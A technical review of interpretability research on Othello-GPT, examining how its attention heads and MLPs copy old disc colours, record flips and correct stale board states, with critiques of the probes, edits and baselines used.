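White has just played b-4 at move 8, flipping the black disc on c-3, which lies on a diagonal between b-4 and the white disc on d-2. He et al. use letters for rows, so their c-3 isn't the c3 of the opening above. They also call a disc "mine" if it belongs to the player who has just moved. The table converts their labels to the convention of the earlier sections, where a disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move.

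| Source | Feature | What it records | Head in layer 2 | Label at source → at move 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 6 (White) | L1M179 | d-2 is white | 5 | yours → yours |
| Move 7 (Black) | L1M755 | three tiles from c-2 to e-4 are black | 2 | yours → mine |
| Move 8 (White) | L1M379 | c-3 and d-4 are white | 5 | yours → yours |

The three features account for all six tiles. Head 5 reads White's moves and keeps the labels, because Black was about to play after each of them, as now. Head 2 reads Black's move 7, after which White was about to play. A black disc that was "yours" then is "mine" now, so its label has to change even though the disc hasn't. Head 5 is a Yours head and head 2 is a Mine head, as the rule for even and odd distances requires. He and colleagues used each head's attention pattern to infer which player it follows, and they call this inference speculation.

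Each source acts almost entirely through one head. For the three sources, the main head provides 110%, 105% and 113% of the contribution, so the other heads combined slightly oppose it. This is good evidence that some heads keep labels and others reverse them, at least for this feature on this board.

This analysis covers only one feature in one game, and He and colleagues explicitly don't claim a general account of Othello-GPT. The three contributors explain only a small part of the feature's activation. He and colleagues say that most of the other contributors have the same or nearly the same meaning, but they don't list them. About 1,000 features are active in each residual stream, so many opposing contributions are possible. The dictionaries were also imperfect, and about 75% of their features were never active.

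The method holds constant the attention weights and the LayerNorm scaling, which rescales the stream before each block. It therefore shows which sources add up to the activation of L2A474 on this board, but not how removing a source would affect the network. He and colleagues didn't test whether changing L2A474 alters the predicted moves.

The tile names are inconsistent too. In one figure, White plays b-4 and flips c-3, with d-2 at the other end of the line. A later figure shows the same move as b-3 flipping c-2, with d-1 at the end, although the text still names c-3. The second line is the first shifted by one column. Elsewhere the paper counts columns sometimes from 0 and sometimes from 1, so this is probably a counting slip. It doesn't affect the argument, because the three tiles form the same kind of line either way.

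### The old colour of c-3

The disc on c-3 was black at move 7. The network needs this colour to recognise the flip at move 8, because White can flip only a black disc. He and colleagues find that layer 0 attention features bring in the discs played at moves 6, 7 and 8, and that the layer 1 MLP uses them to compute that c-3 has flipped. Those three moves form the line, so Black evidently placed the disc on c-3 at move 7. The colour it had when placed therefore reaches position 8 as an input to the computation that updates it to white.

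This makes it harder to treat stale colours as just noise. Even an ideal network would need the old colour of c-3 to find the flip. It would then have to cancel the old colour, or store it in a form that later layers don't use as the current colour.

The old colour may arrive a second time. In layer 2, head 2 reads the board at position 7, where c-3 is black. If it treats c-3 like the three black tiles in L1M755, it reverses "yours" to "mine" and pushes c-3 towards black at position 8. Head 5 reads L1M379 at position 8 and pushes c-3 towards white. The two heads would then add opposite colours for c-3 to the same stream, and the stronger push would determine which colour the stream represents.

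He and colleagues don't show this competition. The "three tiles from c-2 to e-4" are most naturally c-2, d-3 and e-4, a diagonal that misses c-3, so none of the three contributors they name carries the old colour of c-3. Head 2 reads the whole stream at position 7, not just L1M755, so it could still copy c-3 from another feature, but its OV matrix might also ignore that tile. The circuit directly shows how heads convert labels for discs that keep their colour and how the new colour of a flipped disc enters. The competition with the old colour is inferred from how the heads work.

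### The hypothesis about outdated boards

He and colleagues propose that a clash between outdated and current board states is a general source of errors. They write that the "OV circuit may inevitably retrieve outdated board states from earlier moves". They suggest that later states or features for flipped tiles in the current residual stream often compensate for this, but that the outdated information sometimes outweighs them and leads the model to a wrong decision.

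This passage appears under future work as an example of "Transformer Pathology", the search for features that cause unwanted outputs. The paper calls the idea speculative and leaves it for later because its dictionaries weren't good enough. It reports no count of stale colours, no case of failed compensation and no illegal move traced to a stale colour. The hypothesis has four parts that need separate evidence: heads fetch stale colours, other signals usually outweigh them, those signals sometimes fail to do so, and the failures cause illegal moves.

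The network's structure supports the first part most strongly. A source position can't contain information about later flips, and a head can't give different weights to different tiles at the same position. When a head copies the many colours from move 7 that are still right, it will usually also copy those that have become wrong.

"Inevitably" is still too strong, because a head could avoid stale colours if it dealt with only one tile and chose its source positions to suit that tile. The 6 × 6 network has a head that works a little like this. It attends to the position where D5 was played and writes that D5 is filled. If D5 hasn't been played yet, it attends to the first position and writes that D5 is empty. But this head only tracks whether D5 is empty, and a filled tile stays filled. A similar head for colour would have to find the latest flip of its tile, and Othello-GPT has only 64 heads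 across its eight layers for 64 tiles.

A copied colour may also be wrong because the network recorded it poorly, even if the disc has never flipped. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found that linear probes read tiles that don't affect the next legal moves less accurately than tiles that do. The gap appears at every layer and widens with depth. A tile that is irrelevant at move 20 can matter at move 21, so a head may have to fetch its colour from a position where the network recorded it poorly.

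Rofin and colleagues also explain why the network records the colours of tiles that don't matter to the next move. They split the training signal into three parts: the effect of a position's own next prediction, the effect of later predictions that reach back through attention, and the effect of using the same weights at every position. For these tiles, the first part had no clear influence (95% confidence interval −4.69 to 2.74), while the second and third had positive influences (0.55 to 3.05 and 2.93 to 9.91). Othello-GPT therefore learns to store some colours partly because later positions will use them. This supports the idea that heads depend on earlier boards, but it doesn't test whether the colours they fetch are out of date.

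Among other later work, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* comes closest to the first half of the hypothesis. It proposes a previous colour circuit, in which heads copy each tile's colour from recent moves and give more weight to moves that flipped it, but it doesn't follow a stale colour through to an illegal move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) focuses on neurons rather than heads. Cao and colleagues study rule violations in the residual stream after layer 5, where the outputs of six layers of heads have already been added together.

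## How much of what attention writes is copied old colour?

Jim Maar's *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (2025) proposes that the Mine and Yours heads copy each tile's colour from earlier moves, which roughly restores the board as it stood before the latest move. Maar calls this mechanism the previous colour circuit, where a circuit is a group of components that together carry out one step of a computation. The model would then only need to add the new disc and flip the discs it encloses.

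### How a flip can count for more

Copying a tile's colour from many positions works only if newer colours outweigh older ones. Attention weights help because they typically fall with distance. But a gentle decline isn't enough for a tile that flipped three moves ago, because a dozen earlier positions may store its old colour.

The attention weights can't do much about copied old colour, because they hardly change from game to game and each one applies to all 64 tiles at once.

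Maar's proposal gets around this by putting the extra weight in the content that the heads copy. Besides the labels mine and yours, the residual stream has a FLIPPED direction for each tile, which a linear probe finds for "the latest move flipped this tile". If a head's OV matrix turns both the label and the FLIPPED direction into a colour, a disc that has just flipped gets pushed twice. We can add this to the simplified model of a head from before:

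$$\text{push}_h(s) = g_h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}^h \,\big(m_j(s) - \kappa f_j(s)\big)$$

Here $f_j(s)$ is 1 if the stream at position $j$ records a flip of tile $s$ and 0 if not, and $\kappa$ is the strength of the extra push. A disc that has just flipped is always "yours" ($m_j = -1$), so the minus sign makes the two terms reinforce each other. The effective weight of a flip is $A_{ij}^h(1+\kappa)$, which can differ from tile to tile even though $A_{ij}^h$ can't.

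Flip records therefore always push towards "mine" in a Mine head and towards "yours" in a Yours head. This is correct, since the moves a Mine head attends to can only turn discs to the colour of the player about to move.

### What the weights would copy

Maar first tested the idea on the network's weights. For each label, he passed the probe's direction $d$ through a head's OV matrix, which gives what the head would write if it attended to a position containing that label. He then compared the result with the direction that runs from mine to yours:

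$$\cos\big(W_O^h W_V^h d,\; d_{\text{yours}} - d_{\text{mine}}\big)$$

This cosine similarity is positive if the head would write "yours" and negative if it would write "mine". The previous colour circuit requires these results:

| Kind of head | Reads "yours" | Reads "mine" | Reads "flipped" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine head | writes mine | writes yours | writes mine |
| Yours head | writes yours | writes mine | writes yours |

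The colours largely came out as Maar expected, and the FLIPPED direction had the biggest effect on the colour that the heads write.

A second comparison measured whether the heads also write "flipped" or "not flipped". Maar had expected "not flipped" from Mine heads that read "yours" and from Yours heads that read "mine", because in both cases the head writes "mine", and a disc that the latest move flipped can't be mine. The weights didn't fit this expectation.

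There is a plausible reason why the heads shouldn't mark discs as both "mine" and "not flipped". If the heads restore the board from before the latest move, the discs they mark as "mine" are the only ones that move could have flipped. If they also marked those discs "not flipped", the MLP would have to undo that mark whenever it found a flip. The surprising result may therefore fit the circuit better than the expected one, although Maar didn't test this explanation.

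Different heads also do the copying for different regions of the board. Maar plotted, tile by tile, how strongly each head in the first four layers turns "flipped" into a colour. For this plot he removed the part of the FLIPPED direction that overlaps with the "yours" direction, because every disc that has just flipped is yours and the overlap alone could have produced the effect.

The weights show what a head would write if a direction were present, but not how strongly that direction is present in real games. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a head's output could point in the right direction and still contribute very little.

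### One tile at position 19

Maar's main example follows the tile D3 through a game. His tiles run from A0 to H7, so D3 is in the fourth row and fourth column, one of the four central tiles. It is not the d3 of the opening in the earlier sections. The positions evidently start from 0 too, since Black makes the flip at position 16.

Black flips D3 at position 16, and the stream there contains the flip after layer 0. At position 18 the disc is still black, but the provisional board after layer 0 has it as white. The depth limit causes this error, because the heads in layer 1 are the first that can read the record of the flip.

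White then plays at position 19 and flips D3 back to white. Black plays next, so black discs are "mine" and white ones are "yours".

| Stage at position 19 | Reading of D3 | Agrees with the board before White's move? | Agrees with the board after it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before attention in layer 1 | white, yours | no | yes |
| After attention in layer 1 | black, mine | yes | no |
| After the MLP in layer 1 | white, yours, flipped | no | yes |

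The reading matches the current board before attention, is wrong after attention, and is correct again after the MLP. But the first reading was probably right by luck, as it matches the mistaken white at position 18. Attention recovered the colour that D3 had before White's move, and the MLP used that colour to find the flip. A programmer would update the board in the same two steps. Attention also came before the MLP in the c-3 case of He and colleagues.

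The reading of D3 swings twice within one layer, and neither step is a mistake. This is a reason for caution about tile readings that swing back and forth between layers. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* describes such swings in many games and takes them as a sign that the network adds up many rules, each usually but not always right.

Without the correction, D3 would probably still have ended up white. But the MLP would have had no black disc there to flip, so the record of the flip at position 19 would have been missing or weaker. Heads at later positions would then have had less to set against the earlier records of D3 as black.

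The example also shows that old information can correct an error. The flip at position 16 is right, even though it is older than the incorrect reading at position 18. Maar suggests that the heads can use the last ten or so moves to correct mistakes in the latest provisional board.

The same mechanism could just as easily cause an error. Suppose White had flipped D3 back at position 17 and the network had missed it. The white reading at position 18 would have been correct, but the flip at position 16 would still have pushed D3 towards black. Maar writes that D3 can't be white because Black flipped it at position 16, but that holds only if White hasn't flipped it back since.

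Maar split the push towards "D3 is mine" by head and by source position to find out where it came from. He says the result supports the hypothesis, and his illustration of the weighted average gives position 16 the largest weight. The split doesn't show whether D3 would have stayed white without the contribution from position 16, and Maar says only that the flip is "possibly" the reason.

### When the recent flip wins, and when it loses

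A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates the competition. A Mine head attends to five past moves by Black, who is about to play. One disc was white until Black flipped it three moves back, and it has stayed black since. The record one move back doesn't reflect the flip and still lists the disc as white, as in Maar's example. Votes for black are positive and votes for white are negative.

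| Moves back | Attention weight | Recorded colour | Vote if the flip record is strong ($\kappa = 3$) | Vote if it is weak ($\kappa = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | white (wrong) | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.25 | black, just flipped | +1.00 | +0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | white | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 7 | 0.15 | white | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| 9 | 0.10 | white | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | | **+0.25 (black)** | **−0.25 (white)** |

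The head writes the correct colour when the flip record is strong enough for one vote to outweigh four. An equally recent flip may have a weak record because it depended on another flip that the earlier layers hadn't yet computed, and the head then writes the stale colour. The votes for the two colours balance at $\kappa = 2$, and without any boost ($\kappa = 0$) white would lead by 0.50.

A later layer could still get this disc's colour right. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that heads in later layers attend only to the closest moves. If the head in the example attended only to the first two rows, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the weak flip record would be enough, and black would win by 0.35.

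There is also a general reason why flip records work well together with weights that fall with distance. A disc can't flip to black twice in a row, so its flips alternate in colour. If we count only the flip records, from the most recent to the oldest, the sum for the latest colour is

$$w_1 - w_2 + w_3 - w_4 + \dots$$

where $w_1$ is the weight of the latest flip. As long as the weights keep falling, $w_1 - w_2$ is positive, and so is every later pair. The latest flip therefore wins no matter how often the disc has flipped before.

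This requires the network to record every flip equally strongly. It also requires the weights that the Mine and Yours heads give to moves to follow the same decline with distance, because consecutive flips of a disc are made by opposite players. A real network may only roughly meet these conditions. The formula also suggests that the scheme is fragile in two cases. If the network fails to record the latest flip, the sum starts with the one before it and gives the stale colour. If a disc flips on two consecutive moves, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are nearly equal, so a small contribution from elsewhere can decide the result.

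### The test on 64,000 games

Maar then measured how well the circuit describes the attention layers in 64,000 games. He kept only the part of the residual stream along four kinds of direction: "this tile is mine", "this tile is yours", "this tile is flipped" and the average residual stream. He used the linear probes to read the colours of non-empty tiles from the attention output that this reduced stream produces and from the real attention output, then compared the two.

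| Directions in the reduced stream | Agreement with the real attention output |
|---|---|
| Mine, yours, flipped and the average stream | 0.818 overall, up to 0.97 in some cases |
| Flipped direction only | 0.768 overall |

The 0.97 figure is for particular combinations of layer, position and tile. Agreement depended heavily on all three, and tiles differed mainly between the outer rim of the board and the inside. Maar also notes that the mine and yours directions have a stronger effect on the rim. This makes sense because opponents can enclose an inner disc along four lines, a disc on the rim only along the edge, and a disc in a corner not at all. Rim discs flip less often, so there are fewer flip records to copy and the plain labels matter more.

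The small gap between 0.818 and 0.768 suggests that flip records carry much of the colour information the heads use. The gap doesn't cleanly measure what the labels add, since "flipped" already implies "yours". A run with only the mine and yours directions would show how much is lost without the flip records, but Maar reports no such run. He doesn't recall seeing such high agreement for any particular combination with the FLIPPED direction alone, so he chose the name "previous colour circuit" over "last flipped circuit". He also forgot to include the direction for a newly placed disc, which probably lowered the agreement, especially for discs that have never flipped.

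These figures compare the reduced version with the real attention output, not with the true board. A tile counts as a success when the two agree, even if both have the same stale colour. For example, D3 at position 19 would count as a success if both gave "mine", even though the disc is "yours" on the board. So 0.818 doesn't mean that the circuit gets 82% of discs right, or that 18% of the colours are stale. It also can't be compared with the 81% from Garg's classifiers, which measures accuracy on the true board.

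The 82% agreement doesn't mean that 82% of what attention writes is copied colour. The probes reduce each output to a choice between mine and yours, so two outputs can agree on that choice and differ in nearly everything else. With only two options, much of the agreement could also come from chance. If both were equally common and the reduced stream carried no information, agreement would be 50%. If we use that as the baseline, the full version closes 64% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, and the version with flips alone closes 54%.

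The real chance level may well be higher, and Maar gives no baseline for it. At some positions attention may write "yours" for a particular tile in nearly every game, in which case always guessing "yours" would agree just as often. This matters most for the 0.97, which is the best result from thousands of combinations. The same number of random directions would be a second useful baseline. Three directions for each of 64 tiles, plus the average, span up to 193 of 512 dimensions. If Maar kept all of them at once, that many random directions would, on average, preserve over a third of a vector's squared length.

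Measuring how much old colour attention writes would require comparing its actual output with the true boards before and after the latest move. Only the discs that the move flipped differ in colour between the two boards. If attention mostly gives these discs their earlier colour, it restores the previous board, as the circuit requires. Colours on the other discs that match neither board would point to older stale colours or to other errors.

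Another experiment by Rofin and colleagues fits their finding that the network stores some colours for later positions to use. They trained a network with a method called myopic training, which lets each position read earlier ones but stops its prediction errors from changing what those earlier positions store. This network represents the board much less well, though the experiment doesn't separate current colours from stale ones.

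Maar describes the previous colour circuit as a "rough approximation" of something more complicated. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites it more strongly, as global "flip" circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move. The measurements support the weaker description. Colours and flip records from the stream reproduce much of the colour information in the attention output, but Maar's separate explanation of how the MLPs find new flips failed its test.

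## What does the model record about flipped tiles, and does it use it?

The previous colour circuit needs a record of which tiles each move flipped, because otherwise a recent colour would be little more useful than an old one. Nanda and colleagues found such a record using linear probes, as they had for colours. They trained a probe at every layer to tell whether the latest move had flipped a given tile.

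Accuracy is a poor measure of this probe because a move flips only a few of the 64 tiles. If it flips two, a probe that always answers "not flipped" is right about 62 tiles, or 97%, without finding a single flip. Nanda and colleagues therefore report F1 scores:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{hits}}{2 \cdot \text{hits} + \text{false alarms} + \text{misses}}$$

Hits are flipped tiles the probe labels as flipped, false alarms are unflipped tiles it labels as flipped, and misses are flipped tiles it labels as not flipped. A probe that labels every tile "not flipped" has no hits and scores 0. The last column of the table follows from the formula if the scores are for flipped tiles only. As with the colour probes, the first row is most likely for the stream after layer 0.

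| Stream after layer | F1 (%) | False alarms and misses per 100 hits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.8 | 68 |
| 1 | 85.8 | 33 |
| 2 | 91.6 | 18 |
| 3 | 94.8 | 11 |
| 4 | 96.4 | 7 |
| 5 | 97.1 | 6 |
| 6 | 96.8 | 7 |
| 7 | 96.3 | 8 |

The score is already 75% after layer 0, whose heads can read only the list of moves. Some flips are easy to guess from that list, such as d4, which always flips if Black opens with d3. Nanda and colleagues give no baseline for such guesses, so it's unclear how much of the 75% reflects checking the board. The later rise to 97% is better evidence that the network computes flips, since a guess based on the latest move wouldn't need six layers.

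The probe must also be using more than colour. A disc that has just flipped is always "yours", but in the 1,000 single-flip moves that Cao and colleagues studied, it was only one of about 14 discs that the player who had just moved owned afterwards. A probe that labelled all 14 as flipped would have an F1 of 13%.

### Taking a flip back

To test whether the network uses this record, Nanda and colleagues picked a random tile that the latest move had flipped and subtracted its FLIPPED direction from the residual stream:

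$$x' = x - \alpha \, d_{\text{flipped}}$$

They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on a board where that one disc had kept its old colour. For example, in the opening d3, c3, b3, b2, removing the flip of c3 after move 3 should stop the network from predicting b2.

With the edit, predictions averaged 0.486 errors against the altered board, compared with 1.686 without it. At two errors per misplaced move, that is a drop from about 0.84 to 0.24 misplaced moves per board. Random damage to the network would be unlikely to move the predictions towards one particular board, so it can't explain the drop.

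The FLIPPED edit is the closest thing we have to a causal test of flip correction, because it acts on the signal that is supposed to turn the old colour into the new one, while the colour edits overwrite the finished label. If the network did not use the FLIPPED direction, the errors should have stayed near 1.7.

But the edit may also have changed the colour label directly. Since every flipped disc is "yours", the FLIPPED direction probably overlaps with the "yours" direction. Let $u$ be a unit vector pointing from "mine" to "yours". We can then split the direction into two parts,

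$$d_{\text{flipped}} = c\,u + d_\perp,$$

where $d_\perp$ is perpendicular to $u$. Subtracting $\alpha\, d_{\text{flipped}}$ pushes the tile towards "mine" by $\alpha c$, which is an ordinary colour edit. To find out whether the flip record matters in its own right, one would subtract only $d_\perp$. Nanda and colleagues report no such control, so we don't know which of the two parts changed the moves.

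They also measured only the moves. If flip correction works as proposed, removing the flip record should bring back the old colour in the probe's reading, and the moves should change as a result. The single-flip comparison by Cao and colleagues changed the move itself and measured the colour reading. Their comparison was strict, requiring the alternative move and every disc it flipped to lie off all eight lines through the disc in question. Together, the experiments show that real flips change the colour reading and that removing the flip record changes the moves, but neither tests whether removing the flip record changes the colour reading.

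The experiment is also limited to an edit concerning the latest move. When a disc flipped six moves ago, attention heads have to retrieve either the record of that flip or a colour that already reflects it. Stale colours are most likely to cause problems in such cases, which the experiment doesn't cover.

### Why 0.486 isn't comparable with 0.10

The colour edits left only 0.10 errors, but this does not show that the network relies less on flip records than on colours, because the two tests used different boards and had different baselines (1.686 and 2.723 errors). The baseline depends on how often changing the chosen disc's colour changes the legal moves. When the legal moves stay the same, the network makes almost no errors even without an edit.

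The choice of test cases can make a large difference. When Nanda and colleagues repeated the colour edits only on boards after move 30, the baseline fell to 1.988 errors and the edits left 0.112. Lee and colleagues kept only cases where the new colour changes which moves are legal, which rules out boards where the network could succeed without an edit.

The FLIPPED edit removed 71% of the errors and the colour edit removed 96%, but these percentages aren't directly comparable. The colour edit adds the desired label, while the FLIPPED edit only removes a reason for the current label. A fair comparison would apply both edits to the same flipped discs.

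The network may also partly undo the FLIPPED edit. Nanda and colleagues found that colour edits work only if they change enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or that the network may repair the computation afterwards, as some language models do. Flips seem especially easy to repair because the edit removes the record of the flip but leaves the latest move and the other discs in the line, so a later MLP could detect the same flip again.

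### The same record in other networks

The researcher who trained the 6 × 6 network independently found a direction for discs that the latest move captured, which is another word for flipped. That network has about 6 million parameters and a 256-dimensional stream, so the record isn't peculiar to the larger model. Rearranging the earlier equation for the previous board shows how the captured discs relate to the boards before and after the move:

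$$\text{captured} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{previous} - \text{current} - \text{placed})$$

As with the previous board, a probe could read the captured discs even if the network never used them. The experiments did not include an edit along the "captured" direction, which would have tested whether the network uses this information.

The same researcher suggested that the network might develop such a record by first guessing which discs a move is likely to capture, then refining the guess in later layers, for example by ruling out empty tiles. The FLIPPED scores fit this account, since they start well above zero and rise for six layers.

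He and colleagues found flips without looking for them. Nobody tells a sparse autoencoder which properties to find, yet several features in their smaller network respond to a move together with the direction in which it flips a disc. Three come from the MLP in layer 0 (rows have letters here, with a at the bottom):

| Feature | Latest move | Disc it flips |
|---|---|---|
| L0M996 | a-4 | the one above |
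| L0M195 | c-1 | the one to the right |
| L0M205 | c-1 | the one to the upper right |

These features are more specific than the FLIPPED probe. The probe has one direction for "this tile was flipped", whichever move flipped it, while L0M195 and L0M205 distinguish two lines that start from the same move. The FLIPPED direction might therefore be what many such features share. He and colleagues list the labels without scores, so a feature may also respond to some moves that look likely to flip the disc but don't.

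### How an MLP could find a flip

To recognise the simplest flip, the network has to combine three facts: the mover has just placed a disc, the next disc in the line is the opponent's, and the one after that is the mover's. A single neuron can do this. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1 if the corresponding fact is true and 0 if not. Then

$$\max(0,\; a + b + c - 2)$$

is 1 if all three are true and 0 otherwise. This is a logical AND. Attention can bring the three facts together at one position, but its output is a weighted sum for any given set of attention weights, so the AND is a natural job for the MLP.

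He and colleagues propose that this is how their network finds the flip of c-3, the disc from the L2A474 example. The three inputs are the layer 0 attention features for the discs played at moves 6, 7 and 8, and the output is L1M379, the feature that marks c-3 as white. All three inputs arrive through head 7, and head 6 contributes to one of them.

They identified the three features by splitting up the MLP's output. A neuron's activation has the form $z \cdot \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. If we hold $\sigma(z)$ at its actual value, the rest is linear and divides into a share for each input feature. As a check, they removed features one at a time and compared the five most important inputs under each method. For 180 MLP features, the overlap (shared inputs divided by all inputs named by either method) averaged 0.68, which is about the overlap when four of the five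 agree.

This shows that the three features matter most on this board, but not that the MLP needs all of them. A neuron that added up its inputs could produce the same shares. Demonstrating an AND would require removing each feature in turn and checking that L1M379 switches off every time. The method also largely misses inputs that silence a neuron, so it could overlook a signal that blocks a flip.

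The c-3 flip is also easy, because all three discs still had their placement colours until White's b-4 flipped the middle one. If a disc in the line has flipped before, its placement colour may be wrong, and the MLP needs a more recent colour.

The D3 example from the previous section is such a case. The researcher who proposed the previous colour circuit traced the MLP's flip of D3 to a single neuron, L1N1411 (neuron 1411 of layer 1). Its input weights suggest that it responds when C2 is already "yours" and the opponent has just played F5, G6 or H7 on the same diagonal, which flips every disc in between. The neuron covers flips of two, three or four discs. E4 is on the diagonal too, but nobody can play there because it is one of the four central tiles.

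Other neurons seem to be cruder. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* cites a rule that earlier work found for neuron 421 of layer 1: if a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 hold discs, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" (the same label as "yours"). The rule doesn't depend on the discs' colours, so it will sometimes signal flips that didn't happen, and other components then have to outweigh it.

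A neuron can also respond to a flip without changing the model's record of the disc's colour. The paper ranked neurons by how closely their activity matches "the latest move flipped G2". Of the top four, two mark G2 as "theirs", while the other two do something else related to G2. Counting the neurons that respond to flips would therefore overstate how many correct colours.

### A test of the flip neurons

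Based on neuron L1N1411, the same researcher hypothesised that the MLPs might have a few neurons to detect each way of flipping a line of discs. To test this, the researcher defined a set of rules. Each rule specifies a tile that is already "yours", one of eight directions and a number of discs from one to six. It is true if the latest move has to flip exactly that many discs in that direction before reaching the tile. About a thousand such rules are possible on the board.

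He then matched a neuron to a rule if, over 10,000 games, its average activation was more than 0.17 higher when the rule was true than when it was false. Most rules had no neurons or a handful, but some had a great many, especially in later layers.

The threshold comes from the GELU activation function, which never falls below about −0.17. A neuron that meets the threshold must therefore have a positive average activation when the rule is true. But it could be almost as active when the rule is false, for example averaging 5.2 when the rule is true and 5.0 when it is false. A neuron whose activation depends mainly on the move number could also meet the threshold for any rule that usually comes true late in the game.

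In the test, he took a move, worked out which rules were true and kept only the neurons for those rules, replacing every other neuron's activation with its average. He then checked whether the reduced network gave the same FLIPPED reading as the full one on tiles where that reading had changed since the previous layer. As a baseline, he replaced all the neurons' activations with their averages.

Keeping the flip neurons beat the baseline only in later layers. This is weak evidence, because so many neurons in those layers had matched a rule that keeping them left much of the MLP intact.

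The researcher had expected the test to succeed because he had seen many neurons with suitable weights, and in two randomly chosen cases a single neuron had produced the flip. Afterwards he thought his matching could have been stricter and that he should have checked some random rules before running a large experiment. He also thought his code might have a bug, since he had thoroughly checked only the L1N1411 example, where the method worked. He considers the result mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules, but notes that he tested only a very specific set of rules.

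The test was also demanding because a few neurons had to reproduce the flips while nearly all the rest of the layer's 2,048 were held at their average values. The score included tiles whose reading went from flipped to not flipped, but the rules describe only how flips happen, not how the network corrects a wrong one. A less demanding test would be to disable only the matched neurons (for D3, L1N1411 alone) and check whether the flip disappears.

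The failure may mean that the computation is spread across many neurons. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* finds that short rules describe neurons best in layers 5 and 6, which help to pick out legal moves. It describes layers 0 to 4, where most flips first appear in the FLIPPED reading, as more distributed. But its rules can check only four conditions in a row, and a move that flips three discs in a line involves five tiles, so some flip neurons may follow rules too long for the method to find.

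### Changing the flipping rule

If the network stores colours separately from its method of finding flips, a different flipping rule should leave the colour directions much as they are. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks of the same design on several variants of Othello. The most useful variant here is NoMidFlip, which has the same starting board and rule for legal moves as Othello but flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line. Lines of one or two discs flip as usual, so the boards of the two games agree until a move encloses at least three discs in one line.

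A network trained only on NoMidFlip predicts moves in that game almost as well as a network trained on ordinary Othello predicts Othello moves. The NoMidFlip network scores 0.988 and the Othello network scores 0.995, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Chawla and colleagues then trained one network on 20 million games of each kind, without labelling which games were which, and fitted separate colour probes for the two kinds.

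The two sets of colour directions are nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 in early and late layers. Editing with one game's directions changes the predicted moves in the other game almost as effectively as editing with that game's own. In this sense the board code is separate from the flip computation, because "this tile is mine" has almost the same direction whichever flipping rule produced the colour. The directions differ most for tiles whose colour often differs between the two games. In the last layer, the probability that a tile's colour differs explains 95% of the variation in how much the directions differ.

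The mixed network also allows something close to a comparison of old and new colours. At the first move where the boards differ, the middle discs have their new colour in Othello and their old one in NoMidFlip. Chawla and colleagues measured how strongly an MLP in the middle of the network (layer 3 here, since they appear to count from 1) pushes each tile towards its colour in the correct game and away from its colour in the other. The push averaged 2.16 on tiles whose colours differ between the games and about 0 elsewhere, and was about equally strong for both games.

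This looks like flip correction, but the network also has to infer which game it is in, which Othello-GPT doesn't have to do. The average also includes tiles where the disagreement isn't between an old and a new colour, because once a middle disc differs, later moves can flip different discs in the two games. Chawla and colleagues didn't train a FLIPPED probe, so we don't know whether the network marks a middle disc as flipped in one game and not in the other.

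They also tried to switch the network from one rule to the other by adding a direction for "this is NoMidFlip" to the residual stream, using sequences of moves that are legal in both games. At layer 4, this made the predicted moves fit NoMidFlip better, but it barely changed how accurately a probe could read the NoMidFlip board, even on the tiles that differ between the games.

By contrast, in DelFlank, a variant in which moves remove enclosed discs instead of flipping them, the switch worked best in layers 1 and 2. Steering at layer 1 also raised the accuracy of the DelFlank board reading from 67.1% to 77.4%.

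In the NoMidFlip experiment, an edit to the mixed network could make its moves follow a different flipping rule while the colour reading stayed almost the same. So the change in moves when Nanda and colleagues subtracted the FLIPPED direction is not enough to show that the disc's old colour had returned.

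## Do later layers correct the wrong colours?

If the network gradually replaces stale colours, the board in the residual stream should have fewer wrong tiles after each layer. The table combines two measurements by Nanda and colleagues: the accuracy of the mine/yours/empty probes, and how often the network's top move would be illegal if it skipped the remaining layers and turned the stream directly into move scores.

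| After layer | Board accuracy (%) | Wrong tiles out of 64 | Change in wrong tiles | Top move illegal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9 | 5.8 | – | 21.5 |
| 1 | 94.8 | 3.3 | −43% | 15.2 |
| 2 | 97.2 | 1.8 | −46% | 11.2 |
| 3 | 98.3 | 1.1 | −39% | 7.9 |
| 4 | 99.0 | 0.6 | −41% | 4.9 |
| 5 | 99.4 | 0.4 | −40% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 99.6 | 0.3 | −33% | 0.4 |
| 7 | 99.5 | 0.3 | +25% | 0.1 |

Each layer from 1 to 5 removes about two fifths of the wrong tiles that the previous layer left. After layer 5 the board hardly changes. The last two percentages are rough because they come from rounded accuracies. Cao and colleagues found the same levelling off, with accuracies of 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43% after layers 5, 6 and 7. But illegal top moves fall from 4.9% to 0.1% over the last three layers, so these layers seem to mainly improve the moves.

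Most of the wrong tiles after layer 0 are probably discs with the wrong colour label. The probe for empty versus filled tiles is 98.9% accurate after the attention heads of layer 0, which leaves about 0.7 errors per board. If the three-way probe separates empty from filled tiles equally well, about 5 of the 5.8 wrong tiles are discs labelled "mine" instead of "yours" or the reverse. The average board in a full game has about 34 discs, so roughly one in seven has the wrong colour label at this stage.

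### Early boards settle first

These averages combine early and late moves, which have very different numbers of wrong tiles. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* found that each layer's labels are very accurate only up to a certain move. If, for example, layer 0 left no wrong tiles on the boards after each of the first 20 moves, the other 39 boards would have to average almost 9 wrong tiles for the overall average to be 5.8.

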